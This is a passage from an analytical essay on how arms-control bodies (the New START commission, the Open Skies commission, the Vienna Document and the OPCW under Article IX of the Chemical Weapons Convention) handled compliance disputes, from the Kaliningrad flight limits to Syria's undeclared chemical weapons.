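At the end of January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by misusing the exemption to keep inspectors out and by failing to hold the session in time. Bugos dates the announcement to 8 February, but NATO's governing council had already said on 3 February that Russia was failing to comply. The timing came from American law, not the commission, since the Senate required a report on Russian compliance by 31 January each year. This was one party's finding about the other, and New START had no joint body that could make such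 a finding.

On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The treaty let a party withdraw on three months' notice but contained no provision for suspension. Russia argued that the United States had broken the treaty's basic principles. It accused the United States of seeking to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia, and also cited American missile defences, the converted launchers, and Ukrainian strikes on Russian strategic bases, allegedly carried out with Western help. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and said that Russia was still bound by the treaty.

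Russia stopped sending notifications on 28 February. In March the United States proposed an emergency session of the commission, and Russia turned it down. After confirming that Russia would not send its spring data, the United States withheld its own. On 1 June it stopped most notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and said it would not provide flight data from its missile tests. It told Russia about these steps in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's numerical limits, and both kept sending the missile launch notices that a separate 1988 agreement requires.

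### The dispute and the refusal to meet

The converted launchers probably did not cause the breakdown. Russia had tolerated them for five years and extended the treaty during that time. Two specialists whom Bugos quotes saw other motives. Heather Williams thought that Russia had tried to use the treaty as leverage against American support for Ukraine, and Andrey Baklitskiy wrote that the suspension was "a political decision" that followed from bad relations. Once Russia had decided to stop, it added the old complaint to its legal case because it was convenient.

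Compliance was also much harder to judge for the converted launchers than for the duty to hold two sessions a year, which needs hardly any interpretation. The launcher question depends on how one interprets words like "incapable" and "confirm", and reasonable people can come out on either side. Russia did not attend and the United States had not agreed to skip a session, so the dates were enough to establish a breach of the duty to hold sessions. The United States did not have to reveal any intelligence or show that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit.

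This is a good reason to write firm dates into a procedure. With firm dates, staying away to avoid a difficult question is itself a violation. Russia's complaint about flights and visas may have had some merit, at least early on, but Russia should have made that case at the session it cancelled.

The finding did not bring Russia back, however. Russia was refusing to attend the only body in which the United States could pursue the complaint, so the United States was left with public statements and countermeasures, and the countermeasures shut down more of the treaty's verification. During the long Krasnoyarsk dispute of the 1980s, the Soviet side had at least kept attending sessions, even though it repeated a false explanation.

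### Warheads that nobody could count

The loss of data soon created a new ambiguity about how many warheads Russia's missiles carried. The United States could count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. It had relied on Russia's declarations and on spot checks at bases to count those, and by 2023 it had lost both.

In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024, issued in January 2025, the State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads during the year. It had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale. But Russia had been close to the warhead limit when it last sent data, was probably still close to it for much of 2024, and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. The department called this a serious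 compliance concern but not a violation, and judged that Russia's non-compliance did not threaten American national security.

The same report contains formal non-compliance findings on five other points: inspections, commission sessions, notifications, data updates and the exchange of flight data. Each breach was a plain failure to do something. On warheads, the facts were consistent with both compliance and a small excess, and the department left the question open. That seems to have been right, because missiles move in and out of maintenance, and a force near the ceiling could briefly exceed it without anyone intending to cheat.

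The United States raised its concern with Russia several times. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would keep to the limits but declined to discuss the matter or provide any information. As the department acknowledged, even full verification would have left some doubt about the exact number, because inspectors saw only a small sample of missiles. Still, the data and spot checks would have narrowed the range, and the prospect of a spot check discourages false declarations.

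### After the treaty

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Russia says the United States never agreed. On 6 February 2026, the day after the treaty expired, an American official told the Conference on Disarmament that President Trump wanted a better agreement that covered all Russian nuclear weapons and dealt with China's growing arsenal. Russia replied that any wider talks would have to include Britain and France.

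The commission ended with the treaty that created it, though some informal restraint may have followed. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Any talks that took place had little effect. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

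The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said on 28 September that negotiations should have started "yesterday" because the subject needs long, meticulous work by experts (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The November agreement on a dialogue about nuclear risks came from a summit in Shenzhen, where Putin, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

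The 1988 agreement on advance notice of missile launches and the 1989 agreement on advance notice of major exercises do not depend on New START. But neither agreement allows a government to ask how many warheads the other side has deployed, or to send inspectors to look at a submarine's launch tubes.

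## The Open Skies commission and decisions by consensus

In the Open Skies Consultative Commission, each of 34 states had a veto, as each side did in the New START commission. The Open Skies commission oversees the Treaty on Open Skies, which requires each party to open its whole territory to the others' observation flights, up to a yearly quota. The largest quotas were 42 flights each, one for the United States and one shared by Russia and Belarus, which counted as one party. No state flew a quota flight in 2018 because Georgia used its veto.

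### How the commission works

The commission holds monthly plenary meetings in Vienna, at the headquarters of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum of 57 states. Informal groups of experts do the detailed work on cameras, aircraft certification, notification formats, and rules and procedures. According to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, the commission's members have adopted more than 90 decisions.

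Under Article X of the *Treaty on Open Skies*, the commission considers questions about compliance and must "seek to resolve ambiguities and differences of interpretation". Any single party can put any issue about the treaty on the agenda or call an extraordinary session, which must open within 15 days. The proceedings are confidential unless the members agree otherwise.

Consensus means that no party objects, so a state with no interest in a question can stay silent. This worked well for technical matters. In 2015, after a year of American preparation, the members adopted five decisions on the change from film to digital cameras. The commission can update the rules on cameras by itself, whereas a formal amendment to the treaty would have needed every party's approval and then ratification.

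The same consensus rule let a state hold up business unrelated to its complaint. The commission took no decisions from January 2011 to July 2012 because Greece and Turkey could not agree on the agenda (Spitzer, 2018, *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*). Greece wanted every agenda to mention Cyprus's application to join the treaty. Turkey, which had vetoed the application in 2002, thought it no longer belonged on the agenda.

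A state did not have to give a reason for objecting, either. Certifying a new aircraft also requires unanimity, and in September 2018 the United States alone among the 23 participating countries refused to certify a new Russian aircraft. It gave no explanation and reversed its decision about a week later (Reif, 2018, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*).

### From a refused flight plan to Vienna

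Most disputes began at an airfield, when a visiting team handed over its plan and the host refused part of it. The treaty sets out what happens next:

1. The observing state gives at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival. At the airfield it submits a mission plan with the route and heights, at least 24 hours before take-off.
2. The host has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. It can cite bad weather, an unusable airfield, dangerous airspace or a breach of the treaty's rules, but its changes may not prevent observation of any point on its territory.
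3. If the two sides have not agreed within eight hours of receiving the original plan, the visitors may decline to fly. The flight then does not count against either side's quota. The visitors write down their reasons before they leave, and every party receives a written explanation within seven days.
4. If the flight goes ahead, both sides sign a mission report before the visitors leave. The observing state sends it to all the other parties within seven days.

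Observing states often flew a restricted route and recorded an objection. Russia rejected three American flight plans in 2017, and the observing states shortened their routes "under protest", according to the US State Department. They still got some of the images they wanted, and because they had protested, Russia could not later claim that they had accepted the restriction. The two sides rarely disagreed about what had happened on a flight, because the host's personnel were on board and signed the report.

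The treaty has a separate procedure for doubts about equipment. A state that suspects a camera does not match the certified one notifies all the other parties. The aircraft's owner must then repair, adjust or replace the camera if necessary. On request, the owner must also prove the camera's performance on a demonstration flight the next time the aircraft is used, and other states with the same concern can send people to watch. The question may go to the commission only if doubts remain after that. This is a good way to handle a factual anomaly, since a test flight can show what a camera can see. It did not help with the disputes that damaged the treaty, which were mainly about whether a host could refuse a flight.

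### The height limit over Chechnya

From 2002 Russia barred observation aircraft from flying below 5,100 metres over Chechnya and nearby areas, citing the conflict there and flight safety. The treaty allows optical cameras to distinguish objects no less than 30 centimetres apart, and each camera has a certified minimum height at which it reaches that limit. From higher up, it takes coarser pictures. The State Department complained in its report on 2015, which appears in Vessel of Interest's *Russian violations of the Open Skies Treaty?* (2016), that Russia's height limits over Chechnya and part of the Moscow region kept most American camera configurations from reaching 30 centimetres. Four other countries could not reach it with any of their configurations.

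The dispute was mainly about what the rule meant, though it was partly about facts, because Russia knew far more than its visitors about the danger to aircraft. A host may propose a different altitude over dangerous airspace, provided that visitors can still observe every point. Russia could argue that a coarser picture still counted as an observation, because the treaty set 30 centimetres as the sharpest resolution allowed and did not promise it to every visitor. The United States could reply that a permanent altitude limit took away much of the value of the flight.

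The United States got the issue onto the agenda of the working group on rules and procedures. According to *Goodbye, Open Skies?* (Graef 2020), the parties resolved the Chechnya dispute in 2016. Russia had formally ended its counter-terrorism operation there in 2009, so its safety argument had weakened over the years, and it could probably drop the limit without much embarrassment. In 2016 the United States also opened all its island territories to flights, as Russia had repeatedly asked. The two moves may have been a trade, but the commission's confidentiality makes this hard to establish.

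### 500 kilometres over Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a small, heavily militarized Russian region between Poland and Lithuania, cut off from the rest of Russia. Observation flights over it start from Kubinka, an airfield near Moscow, and may cover up to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 a Polish mission used much of that distance to fly back and forth over the region. Russia had approved the plan, and Russians were on board, but the flight disrupted civilian air traffic. Russia then announced that no mission could fly more than 500 kilometres over Kaliningrad.

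Other states kept proposing routes longer than the limit. In 2015 Russia rejected such routes from five missions, including a Romanian–American plan for 772 kilometres. Poland took the matter to the commission in a working paper that 15 states co-sponsored.

The legal argument was about the commission's Decision 3/04. The United States cited two of its provisions. One forbids a state to reduce the maximum flight distance of an existing airfield. The other forbids any arrangement for covering a state's territory that increases the number of flights needed to observe all of it. The United States argued that Russia had broken the first by imposing a lower limit on flights from Kubinka, and the second because 500 kilometres was too short to cover Kaliningrad in one flight.

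The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) says that Russia tried and failed to negotiate some restraint after missions flew about 1,600 kilometres over Kaliningrad. Russia maintained that a state may designate additional airfields with their own maximum distances, as the United States had done for Alaska. The total distance allowed from Kubinka was still 5,500 kilometres, and a mission could still reach any point in Kaliningrad. Russia also calculated that one flight could photograph between 77 and 98 percent of Kaliningrad, but only 2.7 percent of Alaska.

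Both sides' claims about coverage could be true, because Russia meant whether a flight could reach any chosen point and the United States meant whether one flight could cover them all. The region covers about 15,000 square kilometres, so a 500-kilometre flight could photograph all of it only if the strip averaged 30 kilometres wide and never overlapped. How much a flight covers depends on its cameras and altitude. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight* reported the American view that the 500-kilometre limit was about half the distance needed, while Graef thought it was only slightly too short. Russia's own figure was 77 to 98 percent coverage, even assuming the widest possible strip.

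The parties could have settled the coverage question with a map and the camera specifications. The more important disagreement was about whether Russia could set the limit on its own, and the United States had the better case. The parties had agreed to Alaska's limits in the treaty itself. Russia had a real air traffic problem, but it imposed a remedy before the commission had agreed to one.

At a commission session in September 2017, the United States responded with its own limits on Russian flights, which came to include a 900-kilometre limit over Hawaii and the loss of overnight stops at some airfields. Russia then restricted the airfields that American crews could use. In February 2020, Russia allowed a joint American, Estonian and Lithuanian mission to fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. The extra five kilometres made no military difference, but Russia called them a goodwill gesture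 and said it hoped they would lead to an arrangement.

### The border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia

In the next case, the parties disagreed about whether a rule applied, though nobody disputed the facts or the rule's wording. An observation aircraft may not come within ten kilometres of the border with a neighbouring state that is outside the treaty. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognized two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent. From 2010 it refused flights within ten kilometres of them, on the grounds that they were states that had never joined the treaty. The other Open Skies parties considered both regions part of Georgia, which had joined, and saw no basis for the restriction.

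Georgia then barred Russian observation flights over its territory in 2012. Russia had the stronger argument on this point, because the treaty obliges every party to accept flights. But Georgia thought that accepting Russia's border restriction would mean recognizing the two regions as independent.

The commission could hardly decide where Georgia's borders were. Russia itself said that the treaty's procedures were not designed to settle such political disagreements. The closed strip mattered little in practice, since it was 0.02 percent of Russian territory and some cameras could photograph it from outside.

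Graef notes that Georgia and Russia still flew over each other's territory just after the war, Georgia in 2009 and 2010 and Russia in 2009 and 2011, each time with Britain as a partner. Graef suggested returning to that practice and adding a statement that the flights did not affect the legal status of the regions. In April 2018 Russia lifted the restriction on the condition that Georgia accept Russian flights. Georgia did not, and a year later Russia refused a Swedish, German and American mission access to the strip.

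### The year without flights

The border dispute stopped all quota flights because of how the members divided them. Each autumn they agree on who may fly over whom in the following year. Russia regularly asked for a flight over Georgia, which Georgia was sure to refuse. According to Deep Cuts' *How to fix, preserve and strengthen the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the United States and its allies had avoided a confrontation by claiming all the flights Georgia had to accept, before Russia could bid for one. In the talks on flights for 2018, this failed "through some level of confusion", and Russia submitted a bid.

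Georgia refused to approve the whole package, so flights between countries that were not involved in the dispute stopped too. The parties had flown about 100 missions in 2017. In 2018 their crews kept in practice with training flights. The parties agreed on a slightly different distribution on 22 October, and flights resumed in 2019. Russia had given up its request for a flight over Georgia, although it still insisted on its right to one.

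If the members cannot agree on a particular state's flights within three weeks, the treaty by default keeps that state's distribution from the previous year in force. It is unclear why this did not keep the other flights going. Such a default should limit the damage from a dispute between two members, but only if it takes effect without another consensus decision.

The commission had no factual question to investigate here either. Georgia was using its vote on the quotas to protect its position on the border. The consensus rule could also put pressure on a state that was in the right. In 2015 Russia demanded that Ukraine pay in advance for flights over Russia, although a commission decision provided for payment afterwards. Ukraine refused and could not fly alone over Russia that year. It then did not request solo flights for 2016, to avoid delaying the quotas for everyone else.

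### Two withdrawals

For years the State Department's public reports expressed serious concern about Russia's restrictions without formally finding a violation. Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, says the department first formally found a violation in the 2018 report, which was the first written entirely under President Donald Trump. Russia had imposed the Kaliningrad limit four years earlier. As with New START, this was a finding by one party, because the Open Skies treaty has no body that can find a violation over a member's objection.

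In 2020 the United States accused Russia of another violation, and this one did depend on disputed facts. Russia had approved a two-part American and Canadian flight in September 2019, but on the day of the second part it barred the aircraft from the area of a large military exercise. Russia said that its air traffic controllers could not guarantee safety and that it had offered other dates. The United States called the refusal improper. The visitors could not check what the controllers knew, and a flight after the exercise ended would not have shown them the same thing.

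On 21 May 2020 the United States announced that it would leave the treaty, and it left six months later. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia's violations had destroyed the treaty's value for building confidence. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*, reported the opposing view that the breaches did not defeat the treaty's purpose and that diplomacy could resolve them. Four Democratic senators cited Chechnya as proof. Ten NATO members and two partner countries shared the concern about Russia's conduct but regretted the withdrawal and said they would carry on with the treaty.

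The critics were probably right about Kaliningrad. Deep Cuts proposed splitting long missions into shorter flights with breaks, or giving Kaliningrad its own airfield and distance limit. It also suggested a protocol pairing reasonable limits there with an end to the American restrictions on Alaska and Hawaii. These changes would have required little of either side. The United States had said little about exactly what Russia would have to do to return to compliance. Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official, dismissed the February flight because Russia seemed to treat its obligations as "guidelines or options". His complaint about Russia's attitude was fair, but it gave the other members no proposal to work on. The Georgian border problem was much harder to settle, though the parties had tolerated it for a decade.

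Russia worried that NATO members would pass pictures of its territory to the United States after the American withdrawal. On 11 December 2020 it proposed a commission decision on data security, for discussion in late January. Before the members could meet, it demanded that they accept the text in legally binding form by 1 January. Graef records in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that 16 European states rejected the ultimatum but were willing to keep talking in the commission. Russia left on 18 December 2021.

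In 2026 the treaty still has 32 parties, including Belarus and Ukraine, and the commission continues to meet in Vienna. The parties no longer have the right to fly over Russia, which together with Belarus had received almost a third of all flights. NATO members agreed among themselves not to fly over one another, so most of the remaining parties have few places to observe. By the end of 2021 the parties had not agreed on quotas for 2022.

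### The Vienna Document's 48 hours

All these states, including Russia and the United States, also share the Vienna Document, a set of politically binding OSCE commitments on military transparency whose current version dates from 2011. It includes a procedure for unusual military activities, which any state can start without the consent of the others:

1. A state that is worried about significant, unscheduled activity by another's forces outside their normal peacetime locations sends a request for an explanation.
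2. The other state has to reply within 48 hours.
3. If the reply does not remove the concern, the asking state can request a meeting, which has to take place within another 48 hours.
4. Either state can then ask for a meeting of all the participating states.

In February 2022 Ukraine used this procedure to ask Russia about the troops massing near its border and in occupied Crimea. On 13 February the Ukrainian foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, announced that Russia had not answered and that Ukraine was requesting a meeting. Russia did not attend that meeting or the one on 18 February, to which all the participating states were invited. At the latter, the American ambassador put the number of Russian personnel in and near Ukraine at 169,000 to 190,000. Russia invaded on 24 February.

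Ukraine's question went from a letter to a meeting of the full membership in about a week, while the Kaliningrad dispute had been before the Open Skies commission for six years. Russia could not veto the question or the meetings, but nobody could use the procedure to make Russia answer. The other states already knew about the troops from satellites. They lacked a reliable account of what the troops were for, which a government planning an invasion would not give them.

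Russia's failure to answer within 48 hours still made a harmless explanation less likely, because a state that had one would have had good reason to give it by the deadline. In 2014, amid similar fears about Russian forces near Ukraine, Open Skies parties flew about 20 missions over the Russian side of the border. They could no longer do this in February 2022 because Russia had left the treaty two months earlier.

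## Clarification requests under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a questioned state ten days to answer, compared with 48 hours under the Vienna Document, but it also specifies what happens if the answer is inadequate. The first seven paragraphs of Article IX set out the steps, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries them out. All its members meet as the Conference of the States Parties, 41 of them sit on the Executive Council, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General employs the inspectors.

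Members have settled most doubts in the early steps of this process. Late paperwork and missed deadlines usually led to offers of help or a new timetable. Public questions to Russia about two poisonings produced no useful explanation. Syria answered questions about its weapons declaration for a decade, but inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets only after its government fell.

### From a direct question to a special session

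Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members "shall" consult one another on any matter to do with carrying out the treaty, but they only "should" try to clear up a doubt among themselves before demanding an inspection. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that "shall" creates a legal duty and "should" does not. A state may therefore go straight to a challenge inspection. If it prefers to ask questions, it has these options:

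1. It can ask the other state directly, which then has the ten days to answer. The two can also agree on an inspection or any other procedure of their own.
2. It can ask the Council for whatever relevant information the Council already holds, within the limits of the Convention's confidentiality rules.
3. It can ask the Council to obtain an answer through the Director-General. The same ten days apply, plus a day at each end for the Council to pass on the question and the reply.
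4. If it finds the reply inadequate, it can have the Council ask again. The Council may then call on the Director-General to set up a group of experts, who write a factual report.
5. If it is still not satisfied, it can request a special session of the Council. Any state involved in the matter can take part, even without a seat on the Council.
6. Once 60 days have passed since its request reached the Council, or sooner if it thinks the matter urgent, it can request a special session of the Conference. A third of the members have to support this.

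The first exchange through the Council can take up to 12 days, but Article IX sets no deadline for the second reply or for the experts' report. If the second exchange takes as long as the first, 36 of the 60 days remain for the experts and the special Council session. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the Convention notes that the report would be useful only if it arrived within the 60 days.

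The experts would also be limited to examining "all available information and data", and these paragraphs give them no right to visit a site. They could judge whether a factory's purchases of a chemical make sense for its stated pesticide production, but they would need the questioned state's permission to go inside.

Their report would also need a method that the members trusted. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, writes that a technical finding can help settle a legal question only if it bears directly on that question, other scientists can reproduce it within a known margin of error, and there are generally accepted criteria for turning the measurement into a conclusion. Trapp is a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years.

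A state can have its question forwarded, and can reject the reply, without a vote. It needs other states' support to have experts called in or to convene a special session of the Conference. The Council decides whether to call for experts. It decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, so no single state can block a decision the way Georgia did in the Open Skies commission. A special session requires the support of a third of the Conference's 193 members, or about 65 states.

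The clarification procedure can end without anyone deciding whether the questioned state broke the Convention. At either special session, the members consider the matter and may recommend measures. It is unclear who would have the authority to decide whether a state has complied. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* says the Council should address concerns about compliance but not decide the question. Trapp reports that the negotiators disagreed about this, and infers from the Council's voting rules that it does have the power. Trapp's reading seems better, because the usual explanation for those rules is that one objector should not be able to block a prompt decision on a possible violation.

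A state under suspicion can also start the process. Paragraph 5 lets it ask the Council to clarify a situation that others have found ambiguous, and the Council must give it appropriate assistance. This could suit a government that faces rumours but no formal question. However, the Council informs all members of the requests it receives, so a direct exchange of letters is more discreet.

The Secretariat's inspectors can also raise a doubt without a request from any government. If the Secretariat finds something ambiguous in its verification work, such as an anomaly during a routine inspection, it first consults the state concerned. If that does not resolve the matter, it must inform the Council.

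The 28 experts at Tucker's workshop thought that many countries would take an inspection request without earlier private talks as a "slap in the face". They also discussed the drawback of asking questions first, which is that it reveals what the asking state suspects and could give a violator time to remove the evidence. They recommended private consultation for minor concerns and a challenge inspection if there was evidence of something serious, such as weapons production. This is sensible advice for physical evidence that can be moved, but delay matters less when the evidence is a document that both sides already have.

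### Late declarations and missed deadlines

When the Convention took effect in 1997, its members had to declare any chemical weapons they had and the relevant parts of their chemical industry. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the initial declarations were still missing. Governments had usually failed to submit them because they had not prepared, did not know what they had to declare, or lacked the staff and laws to collect the information, although some could in principle have been hiding weapons. The United States was late with its industry declaration because it had been slow to pass the necessary legislation.

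The Convention does not rank violations by severity, so a missing form and a hidden arsenal can both count as non-compliance. According to Trapp, the OPCW treated many of the administrative failures as "implementation deficiencies" and avoided calling them non-compliance so as not to create animosity. The Secretariat sent reminders, then visited governments to help with their declarations and, where possible, collected the papers on the spot. It also helped draft laws and regularly reported to the members on progress in meeting each obligation.

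In 2003 the members adopted an action plan that gave states two years to set up national authorities and pass laws. The deadline proved too short, and the Conference agreed on follow-up measures in 2005. In 2013, about half the members (97 states) still had to adopt some of the necessary measures. The friendly approach was slow, but it probably achieved more than accusations would have, because many of these governments lacked the capacity to comply. However, it meant that a state with something to hide could pass for years as merely disorganized.

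Other gaps came from the rules themselves. The commission that prepared for the treaty to take effect had left more than 60 issues unresolved. One was how to define a former facility for developing chemical weapons, so two states with similar sites could declare different things and both believe they had complied. In 2003 the members urged the Council to finish this work quickly, but by 2019 it still had not. In the meantime, a state unsure whether it had to declare a facility could ask the Secretariat to visit and evaluate it.

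Austria and Germany raised one such problem before they acted. Austria had found a small number of old chemical weapons and had no plant to destroy them. Sending them to Germany looked like a transfer of chemical weapons, which the Convention forbids, but keeping them would have broken the duty to destroy them. The two governments explained this in a joint paper in March 2007, and the Council approved the shipment on certain conditions. If another member had discovered the shipment on its own, it would have had good reason to ask questions.

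Members showed similar restraint over a serious breach that everybody expected. The United States and Russia were going to miss the final deadline for destroying declared stockpiles, 29 April 2012. After more than a year of negotiation, the Conference decided in December 2011 that states that missed the deadline should finish as early as possible, set a completion date, report regularly and receive visits from the Council. The word "compliance" appears in the decision only twice, both times in the preamble. The members chose not to amend the Convention, which would have made the delay look normal, and did not invoke its article on sanctions. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

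That approach worked because nobody disputed the facts and both governments were cooperating. Trapp reports that when one state suspected another of hiding something, it normally raised the matter bilaterally, or the Council dealt with it under its general powers. The Director-General sometimes approached a government directly, as with Sudan after public reports of chemical attacks there.

Outsiders rarely learn how private consultations end, because paragraph 2 does not require the two states to report the result. They are more likely to hear about accusations that persist. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at Guantánamo Bay, but none of the three had requested a challenge inspection.

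For about 15 years the Council decided nearly everything by consensus, although it could have voted, and postponed what it could not agree on. One observer called this a "culture of deferral". The practice kept members united while the problems were mostly administrative, but it left the Council poorly prepared to handle an accusation that a member had used a nerve agent.

### Salisbury, 2018

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed. On 12 March the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament that the two plausible explanations were that the Russian state had carried out the attack or that it had lost control of the agent. She gave Russia until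 the end of the next day to explain which it was, and demanded that it disclose its Novichok programme to the OPCW. The leaders of France, Germany and the United States supported Britain in a joint statement on 15 March.

Britain asked for clarification outside Article IX, which would have given Russia ten days to respond. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, objected on this ground and asked for a sample of the substance. Russia denied any involvement and let the British deadline pass. Trapp agrees that the way Britain demanded an answer did not fit Article IX.

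Britain did ask the OPCW Secretariat for technical assistance, and in April the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, without saying who had made it. On 4 April Russia called a special session of the Council and, with China and Iran, proposed a joint British–Russian investigation. The proposal lost by 15 votes to six, with 17 abstentions. Britain was running a criminal investigation and did not want to share it with Russia, its main suspect.

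Britain had reasons to act quickly, and Russia was very unlikely to admit responsibility within ten days. But waiting would have done Britain little harm and would have deprived Russia of its best procedural argument. If Russia had ignored a proper request, it would also have clearly breached the convention, as it later breached New START by not attending the treaty's commission.

If the agent came from Russia, as it did under either of May's explanations, Russia had probably failed to declare part of its old chemical weapons programme. This was the issue most relevant to the treaty, but it received less attention. According to Trapp, British officials alluded to it but never formally pursued it at the OPCW. The case did lead to a rule change in 2019, when the members added Novichok agents to the lists of chemicals that guide routine verification.

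### Navalny, 2021

A second poisoning did lead to a request under Article IX. The Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia in August 2020 and later received treatment in Berlin. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a nerve agent of the Novichok group, and the OPCW reached the same result in its own analysis. On 5 October 2021, during a session of the Executive Council, Britain and 44 other states formally put questions to Russia under paragraph 2.

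Russia replied within the ten days, but mostly with its own questions to Western governments. The states that had requested clarification said this did not answer their questions. Russia continued to deny responsibility, and the exchange clarified nothing about who had poisoned Navalny.

The request had some value anyway. Because 45 states backed it, Russia could not easily dismiss it as a quarrel with one government, and it could not complain about the procedure as it had in 2018. But the exchange showed how little a state can get away with sending in reply. Paragraph 2 requires information "sufficient to answer the doubt", and at that stage only the asking state judges whether it is sufficient. If the request had gone through the Council, Russia would have had another ten days and could again have replied with questions.

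In both cases, laboratories soon identified the chemical the victims had been exposed to. The remaining questions were who had used it and where it came from. Much of the evidence on those questions was in Russia, and under these seven paragraphs other states could get it only through Russia's own answer.

### Syria's declaration, 2013 to 2024

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a month after a sarin attack killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Western states were threatening military strikes at the time. Syria declared its weapons and production sites, and within about a year a joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations had eliminated the declared stockpile. But the mission could destroy only what Syria had declared, and by 2014 concern was growing that the declaration was incomplete.

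In September 2013, the Council instructed the Secretariat to inspect any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General considered this unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council gave itself no power to stop such an inspection, which made the procedure even stronger than a challenge inspection. No member ever used it. Trapp thinks that members feared the political risks, and that a failed first attempt could have damaged the formal procedures.

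Instead, after informal talks with key states, the Director-General set up a Declaration Assessment Team in 2014 with the Syrian government's consent. The team held rounds of consultations with Syrian officials and checked their answers against documents, interviews and samples. It recorded each gap or contradiction as an outstanding issue. Syria could close an issue by explaining it convincingly or by correcting its declaration, which it amended many times.

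By late 2024 the team had opened 26 issues and closed seven. The remaining 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria had not declared or whose fate the OPCW could not verify. One concerned a plant that Syria said had never produced chemical weapons, although the Secretariat's evidence indicated that workers there had produced nerve agents, loaded them into weapons, or both.

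The team's main weakness was its dependence on consent. Member states had never negotiated its terms of reference, so it could do only what Syria, and later Russia, would support. They had not agreed on a standard of proof either, which made it easier for Syria and Russia to attack such work as biased. Progress slowed over the years. In 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's lead expert, and the next round of consultations stalled. A group of experts under Article IX would have had a firmer legal basis but no right of entry either.

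Members also disagreed about what to do with the open issues. In 2017 a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations found the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States and three other countries then proposed that the Council state that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Iran and Russia proposed a text that questioned the investigation, and the Council could not agree on either. The following year the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

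In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the outstanding issues, among other things. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021, about seven years after the team had begun asking questions, the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. The suspension did not produce the missing information.

Throughout these years the Secretariat declined to accept the declaration as accurate and complete. It repeated this position in monthly reports, which go to both the Council and the UN Security Council. These reports continue, for example with the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Unlike the private sessions of the Standing Consultative Commission, they kept governments aware of the question regardless of Syria's wishes.

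### What inspectors found after Assad

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) reports that the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised to help the OPCW resolve the outstanding issues. By June 2026, Syria had arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to its UN representative (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026).

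In May 2026 an OPCW team searched several "high-priority undeclared locations" in Syria's northern coastal and central regions, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. It found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets that Syria had never declared. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) puts the number at more than 70. It also lists ingredients for sarin, equipment for mixing and storing chemicals, and hexamine, a stabilizer that had earlier helped link Assad's forces to sarin attacks. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026).

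Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, said the find confirmed that the old government had "withheld information and unsuccessfully attempted to mislead the secretariat" (Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). The evidence supports this, because lost records and wartime chaos might have explained some of the contradictions in Syria's answers but are a poor explanation for dozens of munitions at several undeclared sites. The team was right not to close the 19 issues for the sake of progress.

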